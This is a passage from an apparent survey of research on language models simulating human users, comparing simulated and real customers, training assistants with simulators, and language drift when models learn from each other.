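*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in customer service. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models, including GPT-4o, played customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks with the same AI agent.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
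| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers volunteered more details than people did, such as order numbers, and blamed the agent less when something went wrong. This is probably because developers train chat models to be clear, polite and helpful assistants, so they behave unusually as customers. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

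*Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were more polite than people, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% of people's. They asked questions about twice as often as people did. But their messages had about as many words, so simulators don't always write too much.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a similarity score out of 100. Separate groups of people averaged 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. These people were acting out written instructions, so customers with a real problem, such as a lost suitcase, might differ from the simulators even more.

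In a small test, Zhou and colleagues used a prompt based on their findings to make GPT-5-mini simulate a person more closely. The prompt made some of the model's habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2, all below GPT-5-mini's original score. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on real users' messages to chatbots, yet it sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

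Fine-tuning on real conversations might still work. The four models were small and had trouble following complex instructions, and none had been trained on the study's conversations. Zhou and colleagues kept those for testing and left fine-tuning on a separate set of human conversations to future work.

### Does pretraining replace recordings?

A simulator can be useful for training without closely resembling people, so the assistants trained with it are also worth comparing. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, changing only the simulated user. All the simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Some were prompted to play a user, and one was fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table shows how often each trained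 assistant beat the untrained one, so 50% means no improvement.

| Simulated user in training | On held-out real tasks | With real people |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to play a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, with real opening messages | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Prompted, with varied personalities | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In the study with people, 283 participants wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also beat the one trained with the simplest prompted simulator, 57.3% to 42.7%. Its win rate had a 95% confidence interval of 53.4% to 61.1%, so the advantage is modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

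Training with the prompted simulator caused a failure much like the one in self-play. The resulting assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 with the prompted simulator and 82.5 with its own. A larger simulator produced a significant improvement only when it was fine-tuned, so a stronger general model didn't make up for the missing recordings.

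This comparison is cleaner than most in the kitchen game, where methods with and without human data also differed in their number of partners or length of training. But the fine-tuned simulator learned from a very large collection of conversations, so the experiment doesn't show how few would have been enough. All the simulators also took their users' goals from WildChat. The advantage was clearest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference in maths or coding, where success depends more on finding the right answer.

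CollabLLM seems to show the opposite, because its assistant, trained with a prompted simulator, did better with real users than the original model did. The two studies used different assistants, rewards and measures of people's opinions. A good reward may compensate for an unrealistic simulated user, for instance by rewarding the assistant for asking about things a real user would leave out. Neither study tested this directly.

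These results suggest that pretraining can more or less supply a human model without new data when a developer has no recordings of a new task and needs a partner that understands ordinary words and goals. But pretraining uses writing collected from people, so it moves the need for human data to an earlier stage. It doesn't always remove the need for recordings either, because Suh and colleagues' assistant performed better with people only when its simulated user had learned from real conversations.

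### Does practice between language models change the language?

If two language models learn together and earn a reward only for completing a task, their words can lose their usual meanings, because nothing requires the models to keep them. This change is called *language drift*. The clearest evidence comes from small models that researchers trained first on human sentences and then with each other.

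In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), agents used English as an intermediate language for translation, and their English drifted as they trained for reward. A penalty for unlikely sentences kept the grammar fairly normal, but the meaning still drifted. Also requiring the sentences to match pictures brought the English almost back to its original quality. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports that agents with no protection against drift ended up repeating words or full stops. Mixing in more training on human sentences stopped the drift but lowered the task score.

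Drift can also be invisible in the text. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) compares how well a trained listener and a person understand the same message. If the trained listener does better, the agents have given the message a meaning that people don't share. This happened even when the sentences were fluent and matched the picture, so a developer who checked only for good English would miss it.

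These experiments are old, and today's much larger models may drift less from ordinary meanings. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) studies drift in modern reasoning models and measures it by KL divergence from human language, the same kind of distance that Diplodocus's anchor uses. But it covers only single models trained by reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence about self-play.

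Hayler and colleagues' models didn't train together, so their use of signals couldn't drift, but they also started without a settled convention. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier in about 5% of cases instead of 75%. It switched on the light in all the other cases, so the light gave its partner no useful information. Joint training would reward two copies for agreeing on what the light means, but not for choosing the meaning a person would expect. Cicero avoided this risk because it used self-play only for moves, while its language model learned to write messages by imitating people.
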